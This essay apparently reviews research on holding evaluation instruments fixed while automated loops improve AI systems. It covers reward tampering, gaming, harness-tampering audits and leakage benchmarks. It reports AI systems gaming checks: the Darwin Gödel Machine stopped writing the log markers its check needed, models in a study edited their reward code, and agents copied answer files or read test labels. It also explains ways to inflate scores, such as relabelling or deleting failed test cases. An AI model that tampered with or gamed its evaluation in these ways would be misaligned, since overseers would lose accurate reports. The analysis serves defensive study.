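# Holding the measuring instrument fixed while an optimiser improves a system

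## What is the instrument, and what does holding it fixed mean?

An automated improvement loop is a program that repeatedly changes another piece of software, measures the result, and keeps the change if the measurement went up. The system is whatever the loop improves. It can be a language model, the written instructions a model receives (its prompt), or an agent (a model that acts through tools, together with the code around it). The optimiser, which proposes changes and keeps those that score better, can be a language model, a search algorithm or a training run. The instrument is everything that turns the system's behaviour into a verdict.

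On a computer all of these are files. If the optimiser can edit the instrument as freely as the system, a rising score may come from a better system or from a more lenient instrument, and you cannot tell which from the score alone. The usual remedy is to hold the instrument fixed, but that phrase covers several arrangements, and a loop can have one without the others.

### One turn of the loop

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop small enough to follow by hand. The system is an assistant that answers questions about a user's past conversations, such as "How many times have I worn my new black Converse?" Code searches the stored chats and selects passages, and a language model (the reader) writes an answer from them. The questions come from a public benchmark of 500, each with a reference answer and a record of which conversations contain the evidence.

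In one of Nakajima's runs, the loop began by asking the assistant 50 questions, and it got 40 right. Detectors then sorted the ten failures into categories. A detector is a procedure that decides whether a given kind of failure is present. Here the detectors are ordinary code that compares the known location of the evidence with what the assistant retrieved. One category covers questions where the search never ranked the right passage highly, and another covers questions where it ranked the passage well but ran out of room for it. In nine of the ten failures, however, the evidence reached the reader, but the reader still answered wrongly.

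Given that diagnosis, better search would not help, because the reader already had the passage. A language model in the role of author therefore drafted additions to the reader's instructions, which told the reader to trust the retrieved text, count across all the conversations, and use the most recent value when a fact has changed. Each candidate had to run without errors and then, on the same 50 questions, shrink the targeted category without lowering the overall score. The author wrote four candidates in this run, and three failed at that stage.

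The surviving change was then tested on 100 different questions. Right answers rose from 74 to 82, with ten answers newly right and two newly wrong. One of the two was the Converse question, which needed a count, six, and the new rule about recent values interfered. Because the total had not fallen, the loop made the change part of the assistant and recorded the decision.

Those 100 questions are a held-out set, which the optimiser cannot consult while it writes its changes. They are included because a change can improve results on the cases that prompted it but on few others. In an earlier run of the same loop, the score rose by 18 percentage points on the first set of questions but by only 4 on the held-out set.

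The automatic test that accepts or rejects a change is the gate. On the held-out questions Nakajima's gate lets a tie through. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, built a loop in which a model rewrites its own harness, the code that runs the model and gives it tools and memory. Their gate compares the number of tasks passed before and after a change, on the tasks that prompted it (Δ_in) and on the held-out tasks (Δ_ho), and accepts only if

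Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0, and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0.

A change that gains five tasks on one side and loses one on the other therefore fails, although the total went up.

### What the instrument contains

The taxonomy is the list of failure categories, and it steers the loop because the optimiser usually works on the largest category next. In a design note near the end of his paper, Nakajima calls the taxonomy a measurement instrument that the loop does not rewrite, because an optimiser that could rewrite it could "move its own goalposts". A candidate in his loop has to shrink its target category, and an optimiser that could change the categories or detectors could meet that condition by filing the same failures under another category or by loosening a detector. A fixed diagnostic layer is a taxonomy and a set of detectors that the optimiser may use but not change.

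The metric is the rule that turns results into the number the optimiser tries to raise. Here it is the share of answers that a judge, a language model, marks as right after comparing each with the reference. The test data (questions, reference answers and evidence locations) determine which abilities the metric measures. The acceptance rule determines, from the metric's values, whether a change is accepted. Even with a good metric, a careless acceptance rule can count random fluctuation as progress.

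The instrument and the system are easy to confuse because the same word often applies to parts of both. In Self-Harness, "verification" can refer to the agent's instructions for checking its own work before it finishes or to the benchmark's official checker. Only the instructions belong to the edit surface, the parts of the system that the optimiser is allowed to change. The verdict comes from the official checker alone.

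Many harnesses run the model and score it in one body of code, which makes it even harder to separate the instrument from the system being improved. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) deals with this by sorting operations by what they do: run a version of the system, evaluate it, select among versions, record the outcome, or pass material on to a later round. Its opening example is a mostly harmless code change with two lines that overwrite the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The stored result is false even if the scoring is sound, so the records need the same protection as the scoring code.

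### Three meanings of "fixed"

"Fixed" can mean that the optimiser has no write access to the instrument. In Self-Harness, the optimiser can change only the file that defines the harness, and only at declared points. This restriction doesn't stop anyone else from changing the instrument. Nakajima's reader model can answer the same question differently on different days, even with random sampling switched off, and he lists silent updates by the company hosting it among the reasons. A judge hosted the same way would have the same problem, which file permissions couldn't prevent.

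Holding the instrument fixed can also mean that its content does not change during a run, so that a candidate and its predecessor face the same test. This allows causal claims. Zhang and colleagues keep the model and the evaluator constant so that they can attribute changes in the results to the harness. They also run each candidate twice, since one lucky run could pass for an improvement. If the scoring script was open to editing and stayed the same only by luck, the comparison is still sound, but someone has to inspect the script afterwards to know that.

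In the strictest sense, holding the instrument fixed means keeping its content the same across runs. Nakajima's loop does not fully meet this standard, and doesn't need to. He ran it five times, each time drawing fresh questions from the same pool of 500, and the unmodified assistant scored from 71 to 78 on the five held-out draws. One run rose from 77 to 83 and another from 74 to 82, so the run with the lower final score improved more. He therefore reports the change within each run and does not claim a new record on the benchmark. His design also lets people register new categories in the taxonomy after validation. Category counts from before and after such an addition are not directly comparable, even though the optimiser did not make the change.

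How long the instrument must stay fixed depends on the claim. To learn whether one change helped, you only need the instrument to stay the same during that comparison, and a write lock makes it easier to trust that it did. To say that the assistant is better than it was six months ago, you need the same instrument on both dates, or a way to convert scores from one instrument to the other.

### Fixed does not mean hidden, or right

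An optimiser that cannot write to the instrument may still be able to read it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested the two permissions separately. Its agents edit the code that trains a small machine-learning model, and a scripted attacker tried both to rewrite the scoring code and to read the test labels during training. When the experimenters scored the model with a clean outside copy of the code, rewriting never worked, but reading the labels worked in every episode. When they blocked access to the labels but left the scoring code open, the results reversed. Using both protections together stopped both attacks.

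An optimiser needs some information about the failures to improve the system. In Self-Harness, the model that proposes changes receives failure patterns from the first set of tasks, but never the held-out tasks themselves.

Fixing an instrument also does not make it valid, that is, make it measure what people want it to measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reproduces a demonstration from Atari games. The experimenters trained a reward model, a learned function that scores an agent's play, then froze it and trained a new agent against it. The frozen model's score rose while the real game score collapsed. The paper's suggested remedy is to keep correcting the reward model with human feedback as the agent trains. This gives up constant content to regain validity, but the agent still has no write access because people supply the corrections.

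Nakajima's detectors are fixed and deterministic, so the same failure always gets the same label. Nobody has yet shown that those labels are right, and Nakajima lists checking them against human judgement as future work.

### Tampering and gaming

The vocabulary for these failures comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Earlier writers spoke of "wireheading", and of a "delusion box" with which an agent feeds itself false observations. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) grouped these under "reward tampering", by which they mean inappropriate influence on the reward process, whether on the function that computes the reward or on the information that function receives. They explicitly exclude "gaming" a reward function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward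 modeling* had already distinguished the two, noting that a more accurate reward model fixes gaming, while tampering may require more secure software and hardware.

Carried over to improvement loops, tampering means raising the score by changing the instrument, its inputs or its records. Gaming means raising the score of an unchanged instrument without improving what it is meant to measure. Neither word implies intent. Wang and colleagues insist on this for their own category of "harness tampering", which an auditor must be able to establish by comparing the state before a change with the state after it. (Their category is wider than the definition here. It includes breaches of permission and false attribution of results, whether or not the change helped the new version.)

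Editing the scoring script is tampering on anyone's definition.

The test data are part of the instrument, so deleting a hard test case is also tampering if the optimiser does it, or if the loop compares a score from before the deletion with one from after. The assistant that answers 74 of 100 questions correctly would score 74.7% if one question it gets wrong were removed, and 100% if all 26 were, with no change to its instructions. People often remove test cases for good reasons. Zhang and colleagues dropped 25 of the 89 tasks in one of their benchmarks because the tasks relied on unstable websites or on inputs, such as images, that the initial harness could not handle. They did so before the loop started, and every version of the harness was then tested on the same 64 tasks.

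Researchers disagree about how to classify an agent that reads the answers. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) describe two runs of a record-matching task. In one, the agent worked from the data provided; in the other, it found the answer files online and copied them. The scorer gave both the same reward. Copying the answers counts as gaming on the definitions above, because it did not change the instrument. Atinafu and Cohen call it leakage and keep it separate from evaluator tampering, whereas Wang and colleagues treat access to held-out data as a breached boundary and so as a form of tampering. No metric computed only from the final answer can distinguish a copied answer from one the agent worked out, so the remedy is the one normally used against tampering. Blocking access to the answers can prevent the copying, and a log of what the agent opened can expose it.

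Writing answers in a style that the judge scores more highly is gaming, and it is the hardest of these cases to recognise. Every instruction that Nakajima's loop adopted for the reader begins by telling it, in effect, not to hedge when the evidence is there. That may well be a real improvement, since "I cannot find" is a bad answer for a user whose chats contain the information. But the judge is also a language model, and if it gives confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct, some of the ten newly right answers may be no better than the old ones. Nakajima raises this possibility but does not resolve it. Isolating the judge would not help because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, isolating a scorer does not repair a weak criterion for success. Someone would have to grade a sample of the changed answers without relying on that judge.

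## Why should an optimiser not edit what it is scored against?

Write M_I(s) for the score of system s under instrument I. An ordinary improvement loop leaves I alone and looks for a system that makes M_I(s) larger. Now suppose the optimiser may edit the instrument too. The argument against allowing this runs as follows:

1. The loop keeps a change when the score goes up, and checks nothing else.
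2. The optimiser can change I as well as s.
3. Within its reach is an instrument, call it I*, that gives full marks to anything.
4. So every pair (s, I*) reaches the highest possible score, including the pairs in which s is useless.

If someone then tells you that the loop has reached 100%, you have learned nothing about the system.

The tampering in Wang and colleagues' opening example took only two lines of code, so premise 3 is less extreme than it may look. The argument also holds with a weaker premise. Real loops stop long before they find the best possible pair, so the outcome usually depends on which available change raises the score most at the next step. That change can be one that makes the instrument a few points more lenient.

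### Splitting a gain in two

Suppose one round changes the system from s to s′ and the instrument from I to I′. Then

M_I′(s′) − M_I(s) = [M_I′(s′) − M_I(s′)] + [M_I(s′) − M_I(s)]

This decomposition only adds and subtracts M_I(s′), the score of the new system under the old instrument. Measuring that score splits the apparent gain into an instrument part (the effect of changing instruments on the new system's score) and a system part (the effect of changing systems under the old instrument). If the instrument stays fixed (I′ = I), the instrument part is zero, and any gain beyond noise comes from the system. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly recommends that evaluations distinguish real capability gains from artifacts of the improvement pipeline.

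Suppose an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. One candidate change to the system fixes five of the wrong answers. Another leaves the assistant unchanged but moves ten of its failures into a new category, "ambiguous question", which is excluded from the count. A third does both, and the five repaired answers are not among the ten excluded ones.

| Change | Right / counted | Score | Instrument part | System part |
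|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 / 100 | 70% | | |
| Repair five answers | 75 / 100 | 75% | 0 | +5 |
| Relabel ten failures | 70 / 90 | 77.8% | +7.8 | 0 |
| Both | 75 / 90 | 83.3% | +8.3 | +5 |

A loop that has to choose between the repair and the relabelling selects the relabelling. Relabelling seven of the ten failures would be enough, because dropping them from the score gives 70/93, or 75.3%. The optimiser would have to repair eight answers to beat the score from relabelling all ten.

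The combined change is the hardest to catch because part of its gain is real. Someone who reads only the totals sees an improvement of 13.3 points, but the assistant's users will notice only five of them. Under the new instrument, the repair accounts for slightly more, 5.6 points, because it moves the score from 70/90 to 75/90. If the five repaired answers had been among the ten dropped questions, the new instrument would have shown no gain from the repair.

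Some of those ten questions may be ambiguous, and someone should remove any that are. But dropping a failed question raises the score whether or not the question was ambiguous, so the higher score is no evidence that the relabelling was correct. A person would have to read the questions to find out.

### Selection is enough

This can happen even when the optimiser is not trying to cheat. Suppose a script replaces the language model and makes random edits to every file in the project, including the list of test questions, with no representation of what a test is. When the script deletes a question that the assistant got right, the share of right answers falls and the gate rejects the edit. When it deletes one that the assistant got wrong, the share rises and the gate accepts the edit. After enough rounds, the test contains only questions the assistant can already answer.

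It is also easier to raise the score by editing the instrument than by repairing the system, because real repairs are hard to find and their effects are hard to see. Over Nakajima's five runs, the author model wrote 44 candidates and the gates accepted 14. He estimates that variation in the reader's answers alone moves a score by two to four points, which can hide the effect of a small repair. Deleting a failed question works on the first attempt and always raises the score if the answers stay the same.

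*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) compares two groups of models that graded their own work in response to the same prompts. In one group, the models' own grades determined their reward, and they soon received nearly the maximum reward while their accuracy stayed low. In the other group, the true result determined the reward. The comparison links much of the grade inflation to control over the reward rather than to self-grading itself.

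### A changed taxonomy misdirects the next repair

A false failure label misleads people, as a falsely high score does, but it also changes what the loop does next. In Nakajima's loop, the failure category determines which part of the assistant the author model may edit in response. If the evidence reached the reader, the author model writes new instructions for the reader. If the evidence ran out of room, it changes how the search ranks or selects passages. Two further categories, for evidence that the search ranked too low or never returned, lead to no edit, because none of the permitted edits could fix those failures.

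In the run described earlier, the reader caused nine of the ten failures. Suppose an optimiser with write access to the detectors had reclassified those nine as cases where there was no room for the evidence. The loop would then have drafted new search rankings for passages the reader already had. If the optimiser had instead reclassified them as cases where the search never found the evidence, the loop would have drafted nothing, because it treats such failures as unfixable. Either way, the number of recorded reader failures would have fallen, as the gate requires.

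Nakajima's project had a milder version of this problem by accident. An outdated flag marked the reader category as one that no edit could reach, so the loop never worked on it. Over several costly runs, that flag and three other bugs caused the loop to draft search changes and then stop. A separate bug in a detector mislabelled some badly ranked evidence as having run out of room. These were human mistakes, and Nakajima corrected them. If the optimiser had introduced the same mislabelling in a change that raised the score, the gate would have had no basis for rejecting it.

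### Judging the future by present standards

The theory behind the argument concerns a single agent that can rewrite its own goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function here assigns each history of events a number between 0 and 1. What the agent chooses depends on which utility function it uses to value the future.

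Let h_k be the history up to step k, and let γ, a number below 1, discount later steps. An agent that values each moment by the utility function it will have by then maximises the expected value of

u_2(h_1) + γ u_3(h_2) + γ² u_4(h_3) + …

The agent can choose all of those functions. If it sets each to the constant 1, the sum is 1/(1 − γ), the largest total possible, whatever happens in the world. This is the joint-optimisation argument with the utility function in place of the instrument. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent hedonistic.

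An agent they call realistic uses its present function throughout, and so maximises the expected value of

u_1(h_1) + γ u_1(h_2) + γ² u_1(h_3) + …

The agent also predicts how its successors will act after any change it makes to them. The paper's main theorem is that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of it still acts optimally by the original function. It may rewrite itself to run faster, for example, but it will not make a change that makes it do worse by that function.

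One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that permanently sets its own utility to 1. A hedonistic agent types the command. A realistic agent doesn't, because it judges the change by its current utility function, and a successor with constant utility would have no reason to win and so could lose games that the current function counts against the change.

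In an improvement loop, the hedonistic rule corresponds to scoring each candidate with its own version of the instrument. Scoring the candidate with the instrument from before the change gives exactly the system part of the decomposition.

Even if a gate compares candidates using the old instrument, the loop has to refuse all edits to the instrument, however well the rest of the candidate scores. Everitt and colleagues also describe an "ignorant" agent, which values the future by its present utility function but does not foresee that changing the function will change its later behaviour. The agent therefore expects no gain or loss from rewriting the function, and may do so by accident. A gate can fail in the same way. Suppose it scores a candidate with the old instrument, finds five repaired answers, and installs the whole candidate, including a loosened detector from the same batch of edits.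 The loosened detector played no part in the comparison, so it could not lower the candidate's score, but the gate uses it from the next round on.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know which of its actions will modify it, and its first policy must be exactly optimal. Neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility functions may depend on which modifications it has made. The result covers only the utility function, so it does not rule out the chess agent reprogramming the board to report wins. If the original utility function was wrong, the realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

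### Wrong rewards and false inputs

Everitt and colleagues take up those last two problems in their paper on reward tampering, which they revised in 2021. Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and receives

reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the reward weights should be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At first, the program mistakenly rewards rocks instead. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects both weights. The agent can also flip the weights by stepping on two tiles. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both weights to +1 and collects both diamonds and rocks.

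The paper credits the basic remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself. At every step the agent values all future states with the reward function it has at that step. If it also takes into account that a later change to the function would change its behaviour, it avoids the user, leaves the weights alone and gathers rocks to the end, so the mistake in the weights is never corrected. If it plans as though its present function will always guide it, it has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the tiles, so the user corrects the weights and the agent gathers diamonds.

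This second design is essentially the "ignorant" agent of 2016. The earlier analysis treated it as a hazard because it might damage itself by accident, but here it does best because it accepts correction. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice open, saying it depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. An improvement loop can avoid much of this dilemma because file permissions can stop the optimiser from editing the scoring function while still letting a person change it.

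These results also hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions, and if the reward for a given moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, not on which reward function is then in force. For the agent that protects its function, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. The first condition fails in the paper's example of an agent that might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Something similar can happen in an improvement loop when people act on the score, for instance by giving more computing time to whichever run is ahead. The causal diagrams behind these results can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one, so the paper claims only that an ordinary reward-maximising agent *may* have reason to tamper.

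None of these designs protects the inputs. In another version of the grid, the reward function's only input from the goal area is the agent's camera, and the agent can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. The agent then receives full reward from an unchanged reward function. A detector in the loop has the same weakness if it reads a log written by the system. If the optimiser can change what the system logs, it can make a category of failures disappear from the results without changing the detector.

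Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to calculate the reward from the whole history of actions and observations. This works in principle if some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, but in the extreme case the designer must already know it. The other is to reward the agent for where it believes the diamonds are, so that it earns nothing from a picture it knows is fake. This requires the reward function to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

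They also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences, so they look for agents with no reason to tamper. They point out that none of their designs makes a badly chosen reward function good. They also leave it to later work to turn the designs into practical algorithms, so for now builders of improvement loops mostly have to rely on defences such as isolation and encryption.

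### The same argument in current software

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, apply the argument to a harness that agents can extend. They wrote the harness in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code. A change that breaks a proved safety property fails to compile. But a change that makes the theorem claim less still compiles, and one that adds a convenient assumption can too, so an optimiser with access to the theorem can pass the check by making it less strict.

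Eisenach and colleagues argue that someone other than the optimiser must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, under separate permissions, and that the evaluator must also examine the assumptions behind a candidate's proofs. This applies separation of duties, the general rule that nobody who can author an effect may also authorise it. They do not report a measured gain from running improvement loops this way, so their case rests on reasoning, as does that of the theoretical papers.

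### What if the optimiser knows better?

There is a serious objection to barring the optimiser from editing the instrument. The optimiser reads every failure, which few people have time to do, so it may be the first to notice that a reference answer is wrong or that a detector confuses two kinds of failure. If it is honest, the restriction wastes the best information available about the instrument's errors.

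Even an honest optimiser can inflate the score if the loop keeps only the edits that raise it. In the earlier example, where the assistant answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, an honest optimiser might mark ten questions as ambiguous without regard to the assistant's results. Suppose the assistant got seven of those right and three wrong. If the loop drops all ten, the score is 63 of 90, which is still 70%. But if it tests each deletion separately and keeps those that raise the score, it drops only the three wrong answers and reports 70 of 97, or 72.2%.

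The reward-tampering paper describes an agent close to the one in the objection. The agent treats the user's intended reward function as an unknown fact and whatever the user provides as evidence about it. Under conditions much like those above, its only incentive regarding that evidence is to make it more informative. In the grid, if the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as it can.

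However, this agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's evidence relates to that reward. It still relies on the designer to specify the relation. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

Recent systems that let the instrument change still keep part of the evaluation fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues against fixed instruments because benchmarks saturate, judges are biased, and agents learn to exploit any criterion that does not change. Its loop therefore searches over evaluators as well as agents. But it adopts a new evaluator only after checking it against trusted answers that do not depend on any evaluator, and it keeps each evaluator frozen for a stretch of the search. *VeriEvolve* (2026) finds the same pattern in other systems with changing criteria, including one whose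 agents develop their own benchmark but do not change the proof checker. VeriEvolve's own method builds new evaluators for tool-using agents and uses an existing benchmark's verifier to decide which evaluators to admit.

A related proposal, *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), would let a capable model choose its own evidence, hypotheses and revisions, and decide when to stop. The surrounding framework would still fix the objective, the data the model may use and the evaluation.

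So the objection is right about information, and that is a good reason to let the optimiser report suspected faults in the instrument. It does not follow that the optimiser should be able to act on its own report. Whoever decides needs evidence other than the resulting score, such as the text of the disputed question or a label from someone who hasn't seen how the assistant answered. (A gate beyond the optimiser's reach can still err: *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that any gate guaranteed to reach a decision must sometimes fail if candidates can depend on that decision.)

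### People change their metrics too

Holding an optimiser to a stricter rule than human developers needs a justification, because developers often revise their instruments and people don't usually consider their results worthless for it. Nakajima corrected his detector, and Zhang and colleagues dropped unsuitable tasks before their loop began.

A person can change a metric for reasons unrelated to the score. Nakajima could compare the label with where the evidence had ranked, and the label would have been wrong even if correcting it had made the results look worse. A loop that accepts edits because the score rose has no such reason. It can also try dozens of edits in a run and keep whichever makes the results look best, whereas a developer may revise a metric a few times in a project.

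However, these are differences of degree and can disappear. A developer facing a launch date who tries six rules for excluding "bad" questions and keeps the one with the best result is running the same loop by hand. The decomposition is the same whoever made the edit, so the objection is a better reason to hold people to the same rule than to exempt the optimiser.

People can run the old system again under the new instrument, which a loop that uses only its latest score does not do. The developer who has both repaired five answers and dropped ten questions can then report a rise from 77.8% to 83.3% instead of one from 70% to 83.3%. This comparison does not count dropping the questions as progress, whether or not dropping them was justified.

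## Do self-improving systems alter their own measurement, and does locking it stop them?

If an optimiser can edit its measuring instrument, selection will tend to keep edits that make the instrument more lenient. That prediction doesn't establish how often real systems produce such edits, or whether removing write access is enough to stop them.

In an early demonstration, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the reward, then gave them access to the code that computed it. In a small share of trials, the models edited this code, although nobody had trained them to do so. The experimenters had designed the series to encourage gaming, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. Researchers have since examined agents whose task was simply to improve a program or a score.

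### A perfect score on an unsolved problem

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a loop in which a programming agent rewrites its own code. The loop keeps an archive of versions, picks one that has scored well, lets it modify itself, and tests the result on programming tasks. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also gave it a different goal, which was to fix a fault in the agent's language model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result as plain text instead of running the command. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

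To detect this, the experimenters had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. A version could earn two points on each of three tasks, one for not imitating tool use and one for using tools in every call to the model.

Over 150 iterations, one version averaged 1.67 points and reduced the invented tool use. Another reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. The agent had disobeyed an explicit instruction and stopped writing the markers, which the check needed to detect invented tool use.

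The checking functions never changed. The experimenters had hidden them from the agent while it modified itself, and they report, without figures, that this kind of hack was more frequent when the functions were visible. But the functions relied on a log produced by code that the agent could edit. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which may be all it was meant to be. It was still tampering, because it raised the score by removing an input that the check needed.

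A single run with three tasks is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens. But this case is unusually well established, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues show the change responsible and report that the original fault remained.

### An audit of five systems

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in DGM's main runs, which aimed at better programming. Wang and colleagues audited the released records of those runs and reported tampering in 63.1% of iterations. Both findings can be true, since the audit counted tampering regardless of intent and a change can break a rule without doing any harm. But the 63.1% depends heavily on how the audit defines and detects tampering.

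Wang and colleagues give each finding two labels. One names the operation that went wrong, such as running, evaluating or recording a version. The other names the obligation that the change broke. There are seven of these:

- a measurement must support the conclusion that people draw from it;
- a record must match what happened;
- a computation must follow its prescribed procedure;
- an action must stay within its permissions;
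- protected files must keep their contents;
- each result must carry the name of the version and run that produced it;
- no required item may be missing.

The overwritten accuracy in their opening example counts as a failure of recording, and it breaks the obligation that records match what happened.

Besides DGM, the audit covered ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs other agents; AFlow, which searches for good arrangements of model calls and other steps; and HyperAgents, a successor to DGM that can rewrite its own procedure for proposing changes. The fifth system, ScientistOne, automates research. Its agents edit the workspaces and shared settings they work in, though the system does not rewrite its own harness.

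| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the average number of findings per run that entered somewhere in the best agent's ancestry and were still active at the end. In HyperAgents and DGM, some of these findings entered in the first ten iterations and survived to the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. The released ADAS records do not show which agent descended from which.

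### How far to trust the auditor

The auditor was a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna. Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy by planting known faults, a practice borrowed from software testing. GPT 5.6 Sol, a larger model of the same family, inserted pairs of edits into real changes recorded in HyperAgents, DGM and AFlow. Both edits in a pair were at the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Luna located 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the planted harmless edits. When Sol was the auditor, it located 86.7% and wrongly flagged 9.3%, at about thirty times the cost.

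A false-alarm rate of 6.3% per edit adds up when a change contains many edits. If errors on different edits were independent, a change made of ten harmless edits would draw at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 48%

With twenty harmless edits, the probability is 73% (the paper does not make this calculation), almost exactly the share of HyperAgents iterations that Luna flagged. On that assumption, a system that never tampered could produce the HyperAgents figure.

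However, independent false alarms would also produce more findings than the audit reports. By the same arithmetic, flagging 84.6% of ADAS iterations would require an average of at least 1.8 false alarms per iteration, but Luna reported 1.12 findings of any kind. For HyperAgents, the numbers are 1.3 and 0.94. The findings are therefore spread more evenly over the iterations than independent errors would be. This pattern could come from a system that tampers about once per change, or from an auditor that tends to return about one finding for any long change, whether or not anything is wrong with it.

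AFlow's low rate is some evidence against the second explanation, since an auditor that always finds something would have flagged AFlow as often as ADAS. But if AFlow's changes are shorter, they give the auditor fewer chances to flag something wrongly.

It is also unclear whether the 6.3% false-alarm rate would hold on real changes. The benchmark counted a false alarm only when Luna flagged a planted harmless edit. It ignored flags on the surrounding lines because they had no verified labels, but a real audit consists entirely of such lines. The true rate could be lower, since the planted edits were designed to resemble tampering and most ordinary edits do not. It could also be higher, since real changes contain odd or half-finished code that a model might misread. The recall figure has a similar weakness. The pairing stops Luna from recognising planted tampering by its style, but all of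 the tampering still comes from a closely related model.

Someone would have to read the flagged changes to settle this. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's output by hand for this purpose, but their main text leaves the details to supplementary material and doesn't report what share of the findings held up. Without that number, the percentages in the table show only how often one language model flagged possible tampering. Estimating from them how often tampering occurred would require trusted labels for a sample of real changes.

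### Which findings concern the measurement?

Even if every finding were correct, the 84.6% for ADAS would not be the share of iterations in which ADAS altered its own measurement. The largest group of ADAS findings, 42%, concerns running a version. In DGM, 30% of findings concern recording. Evaluation is the largest group in both AFlow (38%) and HyperAgents (59%).

These shares are rough. Luna named the right operation for 40.2% of the planted edits and the right obligation for 46.0%, counting missed edits as wrong. Among the edits it located, the figures were roughly 54% and 61%.

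It is also puzzling that Wang and colleagues describe the HyperAgents figure of 59% as changes to "evaluation harnesses". According to *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent in the main runs could not edit the evaluator, the task data or the rule for choosing which version to modify next. The researchers say they fixed these parts partly to prevent the agent from gaming the evaluation. If that restriction held, the agent could not have changed the code that scored it.

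The two papers may be consistent if the audit classifies an operation by what it does, regardless of which component does it. HyperAgents wrote its own evaluation code. In one run it added a tracker that stored every generation's score and calculated whether recent scores were better than older ones. Two of its tasks, reviewing papers and grading mathematics, also consist of making judgements. A faulty edit to such code could count as an evaluation finding without changing how the official score is calculated. This would be a different problem from an optimiser inflating its own score, but it could still do damage, because an agent that keeps a false record of what worked will plan its next changes badly.

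The best HyperAgents version still carried 5.2 findings on average, but cheating is unlikely to explain all of its improvement, because scores also rose on held-out tests. On a robotics task the agents had not seen during the run, the median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Accuracy in predicting which papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 0.710 on held-out papers, though part of that gain came from learning to give answers in the required format.

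DGM's best agent from one coding benchmark scored 28.9% on a second benchmark that had played no part in its development. The starting agent scored 14.2%. An inflated record of the first benchmark would not produce that gain. (Held-out coding scores have a weakness of their own: *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) found that the HyperAgents code accidentally exposed an answer key, which its developers confirmed, although the models in the original runs may not have exploited it.)

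The persistence of findings does not show that selection favoured them, either. An agent descended from many changes will have accumulated findings, correct or not, even if none of them affected its score. To learn whether tampering helped an agent survive, one would compare how often the auditor flagged the best agent's ancestors with how often it flagged versions that left no successful descendants. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison in their main text. They do show that neither DGM nor HyperAgents reliably removes a flagged edit once it has entered the code. Nothing in the loop selects against an edit that does not lower the score.

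### Agents that nobody told to tamper

Atinafu and Cohen checked for tampering more directly, by comparing the score the agent reported with the score from a clean copy of the scoring code. In each episode, an agent worked on one of three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images, or judging whether a sentence is positive or negative in sentiment. The agent proposed edits to the project, and the experimenters' program applied them, trained the model and scored it. The agents ran on either TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, or a version of Qwen with 7 billion, both very small by current standards.

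The study ran every kind of agent under four combinations of access. The table gives the share of episodes in which the result was compromised.

| Scoring code | Test data during training | Scripted attacker | Unscripted agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 100% | 50% |
| protected | open | 100% | 0% |
| open | protected | 100% | 50% |
| protected | protected | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacker tried both routes, so one open route was enough for it to succeed. It ran in 120 episodes per model for each combination, and zero successes in 120 gives a 95% confidence interval with an upper bound of 3%. That interval applies only to repetitions of the same script, not to attacks the script did not contain.

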